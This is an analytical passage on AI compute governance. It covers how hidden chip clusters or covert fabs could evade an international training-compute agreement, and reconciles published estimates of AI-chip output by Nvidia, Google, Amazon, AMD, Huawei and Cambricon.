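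The obvious remedy is to monitor the older fabs as well. At 7 nm, this mainly means adding SMIC and some older lines at TSMC and Samsung. At 14 nm, it also means adding companies such as GlobalFoundries and UMC, whose fabs mostly make chips unrelated to AI. Inspectors would have to find a few days' worth of AI wafers in a year of other production. Once the chips were running, their extra power consumption would help inspectors, since a 47 MW site is easier to see from space than a 14 MW one, unless the state split it into smaller sites.

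Consumer graphics cards are another gap. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, has about a sixth of an H100's speed in the arithmetic normally used for training, so about 60,000 of them would match the raw speed of 10,000 H100s. Inspectors who identified AI chips by their high-bandwidth memory or CoWoS packaging would miss the 4090, which has neither. However, the links between these cards are slow, which makes them poor substitutes for H100s when training a large model. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis but warn that training methods that exchange less data could make them more useful.

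### As training needs less computing power

Whether 10,000 hidden H100s would matter depends on what the agreement prohibits. Chips typically achieve around 40% of their rated speed in training, so a cluster of that size could perform 10²⁴ operations in three days and 10²⁵ in a month, but would need eight years for 10²⁷. The table uses the limits that Koopmanschap and Barten collect from four proposals and shows how many H100s it would take to reach each one in 90 days.

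| Proposal | Largest training run allowed | H100s to reach it in 90 days | Power of the whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI draft) | 10²⁴ operations | 325 | 0.5 MW |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 3,250 | 5 MW |
| Aguirre; Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 325,000 | 455 MW |

Breaking a limit of 10²⁷ requires a very large data centre, which would be difficult to hide. A site much too small for satellites to pick out today could break MIRI's limit, so MIRI's draft depends much more heavily on tracking every chip. This may be why it would require registration of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s.

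Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold at which a measure stops working the "enforcement breaking point". They apply the term to keeping monitored chips to permitted uses, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because smaller sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings. For chips that inspectors already know about, lowering the limit mainly raises the cost of checking.

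A 10 MW site needs a building of only about 2,000 square metres, and its cooling equipment stands out because just 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 100 H100s fits into a 12-metre container, cooled by the kind of unit found on 43% of American commercial buildings. Small sites are also harder to find in electricity records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, against 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Millions of commercial customers draw around 0.1 MW. A small site also has fewer employees who might report it. The general argument is convincing, but the exact size at which detection starts to fail is uncertain, because the figure of 10,000 H100s rests on the one small satellite test described earlier.

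Better algorithms make the problem worse each year. A 90-day run of 10²⁷ operations takes 325,000 H100s today. If algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by two-thirds annually, as in the estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite, a run of the same capability would take about 12,000 in three years. If 0.1% of Nvidia's 2026 output, or 23,000 H100-equivalents, disappeared on the way to buyers, those chips would be 7% of what the run needs now, but enough for almost two such runs after three years. To give the same protection, the agreement would then have to lower its limit to about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the point where the search for hidden sites begins to fail.

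Supporters of monitoring have a partial answer. If no new chips escape, a hidden cluster can benefit from better algorithms but not from better hardware, and its chips will eventually fail. An agreement could also restrict research on more efficient training, as MIRI's draft would. Such restrictions would be much harder to verify than chip production, because researchers can work on algorithms with few chips and share the results as text. Without them, the hidden stock could become more dangerous even as some of its chips failed. A state with 100,000 undeclared H100s could not complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in 90 days today, but at this rate of algorithmic progress it could match the result of such a run in little more than a year.

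### A secret fab

A secret fab that finished 100 wafers a month could make the 834 wafers in the worked example, enough for a cluster of A100-class chips, in under nine months. But a fab cannot shrink in proportion to its output. Even a small one needs at least one of every kind of machine in a process with hundreds of steps, along with a cleanroom, very pure water, special gases and experienced engineers. Engineers also raise a fab's yield by studying the defects on large numbers of wafers, and they would learn very slowly from 100 a month. The state would still have to obtain memory and package the chips.

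Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a covert fab for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex, and that this will probably remain true for some years. They do not support this with an engineering estimate. Their judgment is still easy to believe for the 5 nm class and below, because a missing EUV machine would be noticeable. It is less certain for 14 nm, since fabs have used suitable DUV machines for many years and some are sold second-hand.

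A secret fab becomes more practical as the computing power needed for a violation falls. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that such a fab would still be larger and easier to detect than the data centre it supplied. A state that wanted to cheat would therefore do better to hide existing chips than to build a fab to make new ones.

An evader might do better still with a well-known fab. A plant that officially makes chips for cars on a 14 nm-class process could produce the 2,080 wafers for a V100-class cluster in a week of production and then return to its normal work. Satellite images would show nothing unusual, and there would be no inspectors on site if the agreement covered only declared AI chip plants. Whether MIRI's draft would cover such a plant depends on annexes that nobody has written.

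## How far independent estimates for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD agree

The tally of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, like many of the totals above, comes from Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales. Nvidia and Amazon have each disclosed a few counts of their own chips, which show how far off the estimates were. Google and AMD have disclosed none, so analysts can only compare one estimate of their chips with another.

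### The revenue method

For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI starts from revenue:

chips of one model = AI chip revenue × the model's share of it ÷ the model's average price

Nvidia publishes its "compute" revenue every quarter. It was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 and $111.0 billion in the next nine months. The figure excludes networking equipment but includes some software and cloud services, which Epoch AI estimates at 1–5%.

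The split between chip models comes mostly from remarks on earnings calls. Nvidia said, for example, that its Blackwell generation (the B200 and later the B300) brought in $11 billion in the quarter from November 2024 to January 2025. Epoch AI's price range for a B200 is $33,000 to $42,000, which implies 262,000 to 333,000 chips, or 297,000 at a price of about $37,000. Two of the quarter's three months fell in 2024, so about 198,000 of the 297,000 chips belong to that year. The data table behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* lists 201,000.

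Price is the hardest input to estimate, partly because some buyers take bare chips and others take complete servers. By one estimate, a server with eight H100s cost 38% more than the eight chips alone. Most Blackwell chips go into racks of 72. SemiAnalysis estimates that these racks cost $44,000–49,000 per chip, while the bank HSBC estimates $36,000. Some of that money counts as networking revenue and some goes to other server makers, so Epoch AI has to judge how much of it counts as Nvidia's compute revenue.

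### Nvidia's own count

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells through October, excluding China. For the same shipments, Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers, 8% above Huang's figure, and 2.54 million Blackwells, 15% below.

Huang said "6 million" Blackwell GPUs. Small print on the slide explained that Nvidia was counting two GPUs per chip, one for each logic die in the package. Anyone who missed the small print would have concluded that the model had overlooked more than half of the Blackwells.

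The Hopper result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI's model did not predict Nvidia's figure independently. In January 2026 Epoch AI fixed a bug that had made its prices for 2024 and 2025 too high. The corrected model produced more Hoppers than Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions again, and the total ended up almost where it had started. That is a reasonable way to build the best estimate. Epoch AI's price range for 2024 is now $25,000–32,000, although press reports put the price late that year at $20,000–25,000. Huang also said that the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to Hopper, which would be 5 million chips at that price.

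Blackwell is a better test because Epoch AI left that gap unresolved. Rounding can't explain it, since 2.54 million chips contain 5.1 million dies, too few to round to 6 million. The assumed prices may be too high. At the middle of Epoch AI's ranges, its 2.54 million Blackwells account for about $100 billion, or $39,000 each. For the same revenue to cover 3 million chips, the average price would have to be about $33,000, which is possible if many buyers chose cheaper versions. The model may also assign too much revenue to Hopper. The 300,000 surplus Hoppers represent about $9 billion, enough for some 220,000 Blackwells, or about half of the gap.

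The two errors nearly cancel in the combined count, which is 6.84 million chips in the model and 7 million in Nvidia's figures. They cancel less well in computing power, where counting each Blackwell as about 2.5 H100s gives 10.7 million H100-equivalents for the model and 11.5 million for Nvidia's figures, a difference of 7%. Even the 15% error for Blackwell is small compared with the roughly twofold intervals that Epoch AI publishes.

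### Partial checks

Epoch AI converted Nvidia's $1.9 billion write-down of the H20, the weaker chip for China, into 600,000–700,000 chips, the same range that Reuters had reported. That implies a production cost of roughly $2,700–3,200 per chip. Dividing the write-down by the H20's selling price of around $12,000 would have given only about 160,000 chips. The match with Reuters therefore supports Epoch AI's estimates of production costs, which it uses for inventory, but provides little evidence about its estimates of selling prices.

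H20 sales offer a rough check on Epoch AI's estimates. Its table adds up to 963,000 H20s sold in 2024, and Reuters reported in February 2025 that analysts estimated about 1 million, sold for more than $12 billion. But Epoch AI used that report as one of the sources for its price range, so some agreement was to be expected.

Epoch AI's 3 nm wafer counts for 2025 were 4–13% above SemiAnalysis's. This is a weaker check because both are outside estimates and most AI chips sold that year used the 5 nm generation, so the comparison tests the model's supply side more than the number of chips.

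### Amazon's disclosure

The largest known error concerns Trainium2, Amazon's main AI chip in 2025. The original estimate comes from *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), an early version of Epoch AI's methodology. It started from two data centres, in Indiana and Mississippi, that Amazon had built for the AI developer Anthropic. Satellite images and company statements suggested that they would hold about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips by January 2026. The researchers judged that this was around half of all Trainium2 chips, so they estimated a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2–3 million. Epoch AI noted in the data table that it was "relatively confident" that the total exceeded 2 million.

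In February 2026 Amazon announced that 1.4 million chips had "landed", which could mean delivered or running. On the earnings call it said "over" 1.4 million. Epoch AI therefore allows for an error of perhaps 10%, which is far too small to explain an estimate of 2.5 million.

Both steps of the calculation were probably wrong. Epoch AI now thinks the two sites held about 1.03 million chips at the end of 2025. If so, they accounted for roughly three-quarters of Amazon's total, not half. A revised data centre calculation still gives 1.9 million, but its interval, from 1.3 to 2.7 million, includes Amazon's figure.

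A forecast based on the supply chain was much more accurate. In early 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley predicted from TSMC's CoWoS allocations that about 1.1 million Trainium2 chips would be made that year. You and your colleagues thought this looked too low at the time. SemiAnalysis's figures suggest that production in 2025 was about four times that of 2024, so Morgan Stanley's forecast implies a two-year total of just under 1.4 million. One good forecast could be luck, but it fits the argument that packaging is a sound basis for counting chips, whereas the data centre method depended on a guess about how many chips were elsewhere.

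### Google and AMD

Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom, which orders them from TSMC and sells them to Google. Epoch AI therefore works from Broadcom's revenue. Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI chips in its 2024 fiscal year. Custom processors made up 65–70% of that, or $8–8.5 billion, and networking chips made up the rest. Meta, the other main customer, spent $987 million with Broadcom, which leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates around $12 billion, though the split between customers is less certain.

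The price that Google pays is not public, so Epoch AI estimates what a TPU costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

The TPU v7 costs about $5,000 to make. Epoch AI's range of margins, 50% to 65%, implies a price between $10,000 and $14,300, so the margin alone can change the estimated number of chips by more than 40%. Other analysts' prices partly support Epoch AI's. One research firm's prices for three older TPUs are close to Epoch AI's, but its v7 price is $8,000, against Epoch AI's median of $12,000. Two other reports give $12,000 and $13,000 for the v7.

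The mix of models affects computing power even more. A billion dollars would buy about 370,000 of the older v5e, with the computing power of 74,000 H100s, or 244,000 of its successor, the v6e, with the computing power of 226,000 H100s. In January 2026 Epoch AI changed its assumptions about Broadcom's margins and about how quickly Google had moved from one model to the next. The changes raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by only 5%, but its estimate of their computing power by 36%. Google has disclosed nothing that would show whether the new estimates are better.

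The method is also becoming harder to apply. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said shipments of TPUs for Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta were all increasing. To count TPUs, analysts now have to subtract the revenue from several other large programmes.

AMD reports revenue from AI chips and server processors together in one "data center" segment. It said that its AI chip revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024, but it has given no regular breakdown since. In the second quarter of 2025, the segment's revenue was $3.24 billion, and Epoch AI assumes that AI chips made up 25–40% of it, or $0.8–1.3 billion. If all of that had come from the MI325X, which Epoch AI prices at $10,000–20,000, AMD could have sold 40,000 to 130,000 chips. This is only an illustration, because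 AMD sold several models that quarter, and it has not disclosed a chip count that would narrow the range.

These weaknesses have a limited effect on world totals because AMD and Amazon make up a small share of them. Voronoi, a data visualisation site, puts shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia, 976,000 for Google, 226,000 for AMD, 221,000 for Amazon and 132,000 for Huawei. If the figures for AMD and Amazon were both 50% too low or too high, the total would change by about 5%, whereas a 15% error for Nvidia would change it by 10%.

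### How to reconcile two published totals

Published totals often differ for reasons unrelated to the quality of the estimates. The following steps remove most of these differences.

1. **Convert both totals to the same unit.** They may count dies, packaged chips or H100-equivalents. Even H100-equivalents can differ, because Epoch AI compares chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. A Siyuan 590, made by the Chinese designer Cambricon, is worth 0.26 H100s on that measure but 0.35 in 16-bit arithmetic.
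2. **Match the periods.** Check when each total starts and ends, and whether the quarters are fiscal or calendar ones.
3. **Match the products.** Some totals omit smaller designers, older models or gaming cards.
4. **Match the stage.** A chip can be made but not sold, or sold but not installed. The 700,000 H200s that Nvidia held at the end of 2025 belong in a total of chips produced but not in one of chips sold.
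5. **Check whether China is in or out.** Nvidia's 4 million and 3 million exclude it. Smuggled chips need particular care. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains, its sales figures follow the seller's revenue, and its estimates for China leave smuggled chips out. Those chips are already in the world total under other owners, so adding them would count them twice.

Any difference that remains is a real disagreement, unless the publisher revised its model in the meantime.

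Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that figure to 8 January 2026. Epoch AI later estimated that the stock at the end of 2025, only days before that date, was about 20 million.

| | "More than 15 million" | 20 million | Share of the gap explained |
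|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | H100-equivalents, 8-bit | the same | none |
| Period | Nvidia revenue to October 2025 | to the end of 2025 | 2.8–4.5 million |
| Products | five designers | the same five and Cambricon | under 0.1 million |
| Stage | sold | sold | none |
| China | legal sales included | the same | none |

Most of the gap comes from the totals covering different periods. By Voronoi's figures, sales in the last quarter of 2025 were 4.5 million H100-equivalents. The January total cannot have included Nvidia's sales for November and December, which the company had not yet reported. The table gives a range because that total may have included Nvidia's October sales, and because Epoch AI's early estimate for Amazon ran to December. The rest of the gap probably comes from rounding and from revisions to the model. A higher estimate for TPUs raised the total, and a lower one for Trainium2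 reduced it by about 0.7 million.

A third figure, 16 million, is Epoch AI's estimate of the chips already running. It assumes a delay of one quarter before chips are in use, so it is in effect the 20 million minus the last quarter's sales. The January total of 15 million left out roughly the same sales for lack of data, so the 16 million does not independently confirm it.

The assumed delay is the most disputable part of that estimate. If quarterly sales were growing 2.5-fold a year and installation took two quarters, only about 12 million H100-equivalents would have been running. Zitron (2026), in *Where're All The AI Chips?*, argues that the delay is often years and that most of Nvidia's growth comes from speculative purchases. Zitron's main evidence is a source who put Microsoft's stock at about 2.2 million chips, drawing about 2 GW, and a Bloomberg report that also gave 2 GW for Microsoft's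 AI-specific capacity. This helps to establish how much Microsoft is running but not how long the delay is, because Microsoft does not publish how many chips it has bought, and Zitron could not verify whether the 2.2 million included chips set aside for OpenAI. Sellers also worry about delays. Millward (2026), in *Broadcom Q3 Results*, quotes Tan as saying that Broadcom could ship significantly more chips but was unsure whether customers would deploy them on time. If Zitron is right, the estimate of 16 million is much too high, but the 20 million could still be correct because it counts sales.

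### The newest world total

Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025 remains the newest one worldwide. Its figures for individual companies also allow a rough count of physical chips.

| Designer | Chips sold by the end of 2025 | How the figure is made up |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 10.2 million | 6.8 million Hoppers and Blackwells to October, 2.6 million A100s and chips for China, 0.8 million for November and December |
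| Google | 5.8 million | 3.3 million to the end of 2024, then $12 billion at an assumed average of $4,800 |
| Amazon | 1.6–2.4 million | 1.4 million Trainium2 and 0.2–1 million older chips |
| Huawei | 1.25 million | other analysts' estimates for 2024 and 2025 |
| AMD | 0.8 million | estimated revenue divided by typical prices |
| Cambricon | 0.14 million | mostly its annual report |

The number of chips also adds up to about 20 million, though that sum could easily be several million too high or too low. The two totals happen to be close because millions of weaker chips, such as the v5e at a fifth of an H100, offset the Blackwells at 2.5 H100s each. The common habit of calling the 20 million H100-equivalents "chips" therefore causes little error for 2025.

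That will not last, since new chips are much more powerful than the average of those already sold. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, averaging 2.5 H100-equivalents each. Epoch AI's median estimates put Nvidia's 2026 output at almost four H100-equivalents per chip. Peak arithmetic speed also captures less of what newer chips can do. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that the world's computing capacity, measured in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold over a year, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold.

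## Why estimates of Huawei's output differ so widely

Published estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 to 805,000 AI chips. The company is privately owned and doesn't publish its AI chip sales, so Epoch AI can't divide revenue by price to estimate its output, and the Huawei figure in the world total comes from other analysts. Huawei also has good reason to hide its supply chain, since it obtained some of its parts in breach of US export controls.

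### The published estimates

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate, using SemiAnalysis's own data. Epoch AI has collected other estimates from the brokerage Bernstein, the Financial Times, Bloomberg and the Chinese technology site 36kr, but does not give their dates. Nearly all the chips are Ascend 910Bs, which have one logic die, or 910Cs, which have two.

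| Year | Estimate | Source | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 200,000 | Financial Times | – | 910B |
| 2024 | about 400,000 | 36kr | – | 910B shipments |
| 2024 | 450,000 | Bernstein | – | 910B |
| 2024 | 450,000 | Epoch AI | 2026 | 400,000 910B and 50,000 910C |
| 2024 | 507,000 | Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | Ascend chips shipped, with dies from TSMC or SMIC |
| 2025 | 200,000 or fewer | US Commerce Department | June 2025 | Huawei's "production capacity" for Ascend chips |
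| 2025 | about 300,000 | Bloomberg | – | 910C only |
| 2025 | 700,000 | Bernstein | – | 350,000 of each model |
| 2025 | 800,000 | Epoch AI | 2026 | 200,000 910B and 600,000 910C |
| 2025 | 805,000 | Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 152,000 910B and 653,000 910C, with dies from TSMC or SMIC |

The totals agree fairly well apart from the lowest figure for each year. But Epoch AI's 2025 figure follows SemiAnalysis's, which Epoch AI trusts more than the others because it is detailed, so those two amount to one estimate.

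Estimates with similar totals can also differ in their mix of chips. SemiAnalysis's total for 2025 is only 15% above Bernstein's, but it implies 39% more logic dies and, at Epoch AI's ratings, about 40% more computing power, because it includes far more 910Cs. Its figure of 653,000 910Cs is roughly twice the number that Bernstein and Bloomberg give. This is probably not because it counted each 910C's two dies as separate chips. Patel and colleagues calculate that 13 million memory stacks would be enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, or eight stacks each, which is the number in a complete package.

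### Where the figure of 200,000 came from

The Commerce Department's figure began as an offhand answer to Senator Chris Coons, who asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 4 June 2025 how many advanced chips China would make that year. According to the transcript in Rev's *Lutnick Testifies on Budget Request*, Lutnick replied that China was not making the chips it claimed to be making, and that the United States had restricted the necessary tools. When Coons mentioned a Financial Times report of fewer than 400,000, Lutnick said, "I think probably closer to 200,000."

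Neither of them mentioned Huawei in this exchange. Less than a minute earlier, Lutnick had also used the number 200,000 for American output, but in wafers, and had called a later figure "chips" before correcting himself. The two 200,000 figures are therefore not comparable.

Eight days later, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave a more formal answer. Zafar reports in *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* that Representative Bill Huizenga asked whether Lutnick's number was the government's official one, and whether it covered Huawei or all Chinese AI chips. Kessler said the government's assessment was that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", which is an upper limit on what Huawei alone could make.

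Others then changed the wording. TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China’s Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025) had already relayed a Bloomberg version of Lutnick's remark that covered chips for AI training or smartphones. That version can't be right, because Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year. After Kessler's hearing, Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) changed "at or below 200,000" to "just 200,000". In August the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which focuses on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick that Huawei would be able to "indigenously manufacture" up to 200,000. Neither Lutnick nor Kessler seems to have used that phrase.

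Epoch AI also suspects that the figure covers only chips from a wholly Chinese supply chain, since it is so far below the others. The Senate exchange gives this some support, because Coons and Lutnick were discussing chips made in China and the tools that China lacked. Kessler's testimony fits less well. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* reports that he expected "most or all" of the chips to go to companies within China. If he had left out several hundred thousand Ascends with foreign dies, that projection would have covered only a fraction of Huawei's sales. The Commerce Department does not appear to have explained its method, so the figure may also have been too low.

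The figure of 200,000 chips makes sense only if "wholly Chinese" refers to the logic dies. The 910C that analysts took apart had South Korean memory, and Patel and colleagues found that CXMT had shipped little high-bandwidth memory by September 2025. The number of Ascends with both Chinese logic and Chinese high-bandwidth memory was therefore probably close to zero that year.

### The stock of TSMC dies

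Huawei could ship more chips than SMIC's dies allowed because it had a large stockpile of dies. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls. Those dies would be enough for about 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs if every package worked. A later section explains how teardowns can identify dies made by TSMC.

A separate figure suggests that this is about the right size. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC in 2024 through a company called Sophgo. Each wafer holds about 77 dies of the size used in the 910C, 665 mm². If TSMC charged $10,000 a wafer, Huawei received 50,000 wafers holding 3.85 million dies, of which 2.9 million would work at a yield of 75%. The actual price and yield are not public, but both assumptions are reasonable for a process as mature as TSMC's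 7 nm.

John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, counted these dies as chips when he referred in December 2025 to "nearly three million chips" (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2025). The dies were enough for at most 1.45 million 910Cs.

The Commerce Department and SemiAnalysis could both be right about 2025 because of the die bank. If SemiAnalysis's shipment figures are correct, TSMC made all the dies used in 2024, and a fifth of packages fail, as Epoch AI assumes, then Huawei used about 0.7 million dies in 2024 and began 2025 with 2.2 million. The table is based on the assumption that SMIC made the dies for only 200,000 of the chips shipped in 2025.

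| Chips shipped in 2025 | Number | Dies used, including those in failed packages |
|---|---|---|
| 910B with TSMC dies | 152,000 | 190,000 |
| 910C with TSMC dies | 453,000 | 1,130,000 |
| 910C with SMIC dies | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| Total | 805,000 | 1,820,000 |

Huawei would have used 1.3 million TSMC dies that year and had about 0.9 million left for 2026. Its stockpile of TSMC dies was large enough for all 805,000 chips, so the shipments alone don't show that SMIC made any of the dies.

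This arithmetic shows only that the two figures are compatible. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis call the lower one, the reported 200,000, "significantly off the mark". They expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, or about 2.5 million dies. If that is right, the Commerce Department's figure was far too low even as a count of Chinese dies. But they also estimate that even with enough memory for all its logic dies, Huawei could have made only 1.175 million chips in 2025. If so, SMIC alone can't have made enough dies for nearly 1.5 million chips, and that larger estimate may include dies from TSMC.

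### Yield and Huawei's share of SMIC's wafers

An analyst could try to settle the matter by calculating how many dies SMIC made. This requires the yield and the share of SMIC's advanced wafers that went to Ascend chips, but neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes these numbers.

Epoch AI's example of a yield calculation assumes that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone dies work. The simple formula for random defects then implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre, and at that density only 18% of 665 mm² dies would work. Because the 70% is an assumption and spare circuits could raise the AI chip's yield, the table also shows yields of 40% and 60%. It uses SemiAnalysis's figure of 45,000 wafers a month for SMIC's 7 nm-class capacity at the end of 2025, which a later section examines, and again assumes that 80% of packages work.

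| Share of SMIC's wafers | 18% die yield | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 150,000 910Cs a year | 330,000 | 500,000 |
| 10% | 300,000 | 670,000 | 1.0 million |
| 20% | 600,000 | 1.3 million | 2.0 million |

The results differ by a factor of 13, although none of the inputs is absurd. Even at the lowest yield, 200,000 910Cs would use about 7% of SMIC's wafers, and SemiAnalysis's entire 2025 total about 25%. SMIC's capacity therefore doesn't rule out either figure.

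The share of SMIC's capacity that goes to Ascend is particularly hard to estimate because Huawei and SMIC can change it. Patel and colleagues explain that SMIC gave Ascend a fairly small share because phone processors, with their smaller dies, made better business sense. But other Chinese phone makers can still buy processors from TSMC, so Huawei could make fewer of its own and use the wafers for AI. Huawei is also building its own fabs. An estimate of the share that was right for 2025 could easily be wrong a year later.

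Mistakes in units also cause confusion. Patel and colleagues write that at most 20,000 SMIC wafers a month could produce "millions of Ascend die per month". But 20,000 wafers have room for only about 1.5 million dies of the 910C's size, including faulty ones. They probably meant millions per year.

### Cambricon's published count

Chips from Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer that also uses SMIC, are much easier to count because the company is listed on the Shanghai stock market. According to Epoch AI, its annual report for 2025 lists 127,673 chips produced and 117,436 sold. These totals don't require estimates of yield or price.

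Even so, they are not an exact count of AI chips, because they include small chips for devices outside data centres, which bring in very little money. Epoch AI estimates from Cambricon's revenue that about 7,200 of the chips sold were these small chips and the other 110,000 were Siyuan 590s, Cambricon's main AI chip.

The distinction matters more for growth. Cambricon reported that its unit sales rose by 202% in 2025, which implies that it sold 38,900 chips in 2024. Epoch AI thinks only about 25,000 of those were Siyuan 590s, which would mean that AI chip sales rose by roughly 340%. The 25,000 is Cambricon's total chip production in 2024, calculated from its reported growth, and Epoch AI assumes that none of these were the small chips. Independent estimates of 25,000–26,000 Siyuan 590s support that assumption.

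Lutnick's original figure of 200,000 advanced AI chips for all of China in 2025 was almost certainly too low. Subtracting the 110,000 that the report attributes to Cambricon would leave 90,000 for Huawei, less than a seventh of Bernstein's estimate. Kessler's version avoids this problem because it covers only Huawei.

Cambricon's openness does little to narrow the uncertainty about China's total, though. Its AI chips added about 29,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, at 0.26 each. Epoch AI estimates 530,000 for Huawei that year, with an interval from 450,000 to 620,000, so the uncertainty about Huawei is several times Cambricon's total. The interval is also probably too narrow, because it makes little allowance for error in SemiAnalysis's chip count. A count of 200,000 910Cs, for example, would come to only about 156,000 H100-equivalents.

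### Estimates for 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million Ascend chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents, by adding up four categories of chips, defined by where their memory comes from.

| Chip | Memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Lower-bandwidth memory, possibly Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign, from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
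| Ascend 950DT | Foreign, smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million. The match is weak confirmation because half of Epoch AI's total, the estimate of 750,000 for the 950PR, also comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. If Huawei misses its target, both figures will be too high. Epoch AI also describes its smuggling estimate as speculative.

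The number of chips nearly doubles from 2025 to 2026, but computing power rises by only about two-thirds, because an Ascend 950 is slower than a 910C. The 910Cs make up less than 30% of the 2026 chips but provide nearly 40% of the computing power.

Huawei's output of Chinese-made chips probably grows much faster than its total output. If SMIC makes the 950's logic dies and the 950PR's memory is Chinese, about 990,000 of the 2026 chips would have Chinese logic and memory, compared with almost none in 2025. Only 240,000 of those would have Chinese *high-bandwidth* memory. An official could therefore truthfully report about 240,000, 990,000 or 1.5 million Huawei chips for 2026, depending on which chips are counted.

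The 950's smaller dies make the increase more believable. At the defect density used above, about 35% of its 400 mm² dies would work, so one SMIC wafer would produce about 19 finished 950s or five 910Cs. The wafer of 950s would provide more than twice as much computing power, even though each chip is slower. At that rate, making all 1.07 million 950s would take about 4,700 wafers a month, roughly 8% of the 60,000-wafer monthly capacity that SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have in 2026. However, the 950 uses a newer SMIC process, which may have more defects.

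Another 2026 estimate looks much lower. In Senate testimony, Feith (2026) cited a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei would produce 62,000–160,000 B300-equivalents of AI computing power, or 1–2% of the United States' 6.89 million. Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 H100-equivalents equals about 350,000 B300s in 8-bit arithmetic but only about 210,000 in 4-bit arithmetic, where the B300 is 6.75 times as fast as an Ascend 950. The choice of arithmetic could therefore explain much of the gap, and the rest would come from disagreement about how many chips Huawei makes.

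Official statements from 2026 do little to settle the disagreement. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, the prepared statement for a July hearing on the "AI arms race", Kessler (2026) gave no figure for Huawei and mainly asked for more money and enforcement staff. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June would require the Commerce Secretary to report every year on China's AI capabilities and to assess chips from Huawei and other leading designers in that report. The report would be most useful if it stated separately how many chips Huawei shipped and how many contained Chinese dies.

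### What each side takes from the numbers

Supporters of export controls have cited the low figure most. In July 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) used it in a letter opposing sales of Nvidia's H20 to China. The committee compared Huawei's 200,000 chips with the more than 14 million that American companies would deploy that year, and argued that Chinese buyers who lost the H20 could not simply switch to domestic chips. Medill on the Hill reported that Oren Cass, an economist at the think tank American Compass, made a similar argument at a House hearing, comparing "a couple hundred thousand" Huawei chips with millions of American ones.

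The comparison exaggerates a real gap. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips in 2025, and that all the designers it covers sold just over 10 million H100-equivalents. The figure of 14 million is hard to reconcile with either estimate. Epoch AI's figures for Huawei and for the total give Huawei about 5% of the computing power sold that year, rather than the 1.4% that the letter's figures suggest. A gap that large still supports the committee's main point that Huawei could not replace American suppliers.

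Kessler drew a more cautious conclusion from the same figure. He warned Congress against "a false sense of security" because China was investing heavily and catching up quickly.

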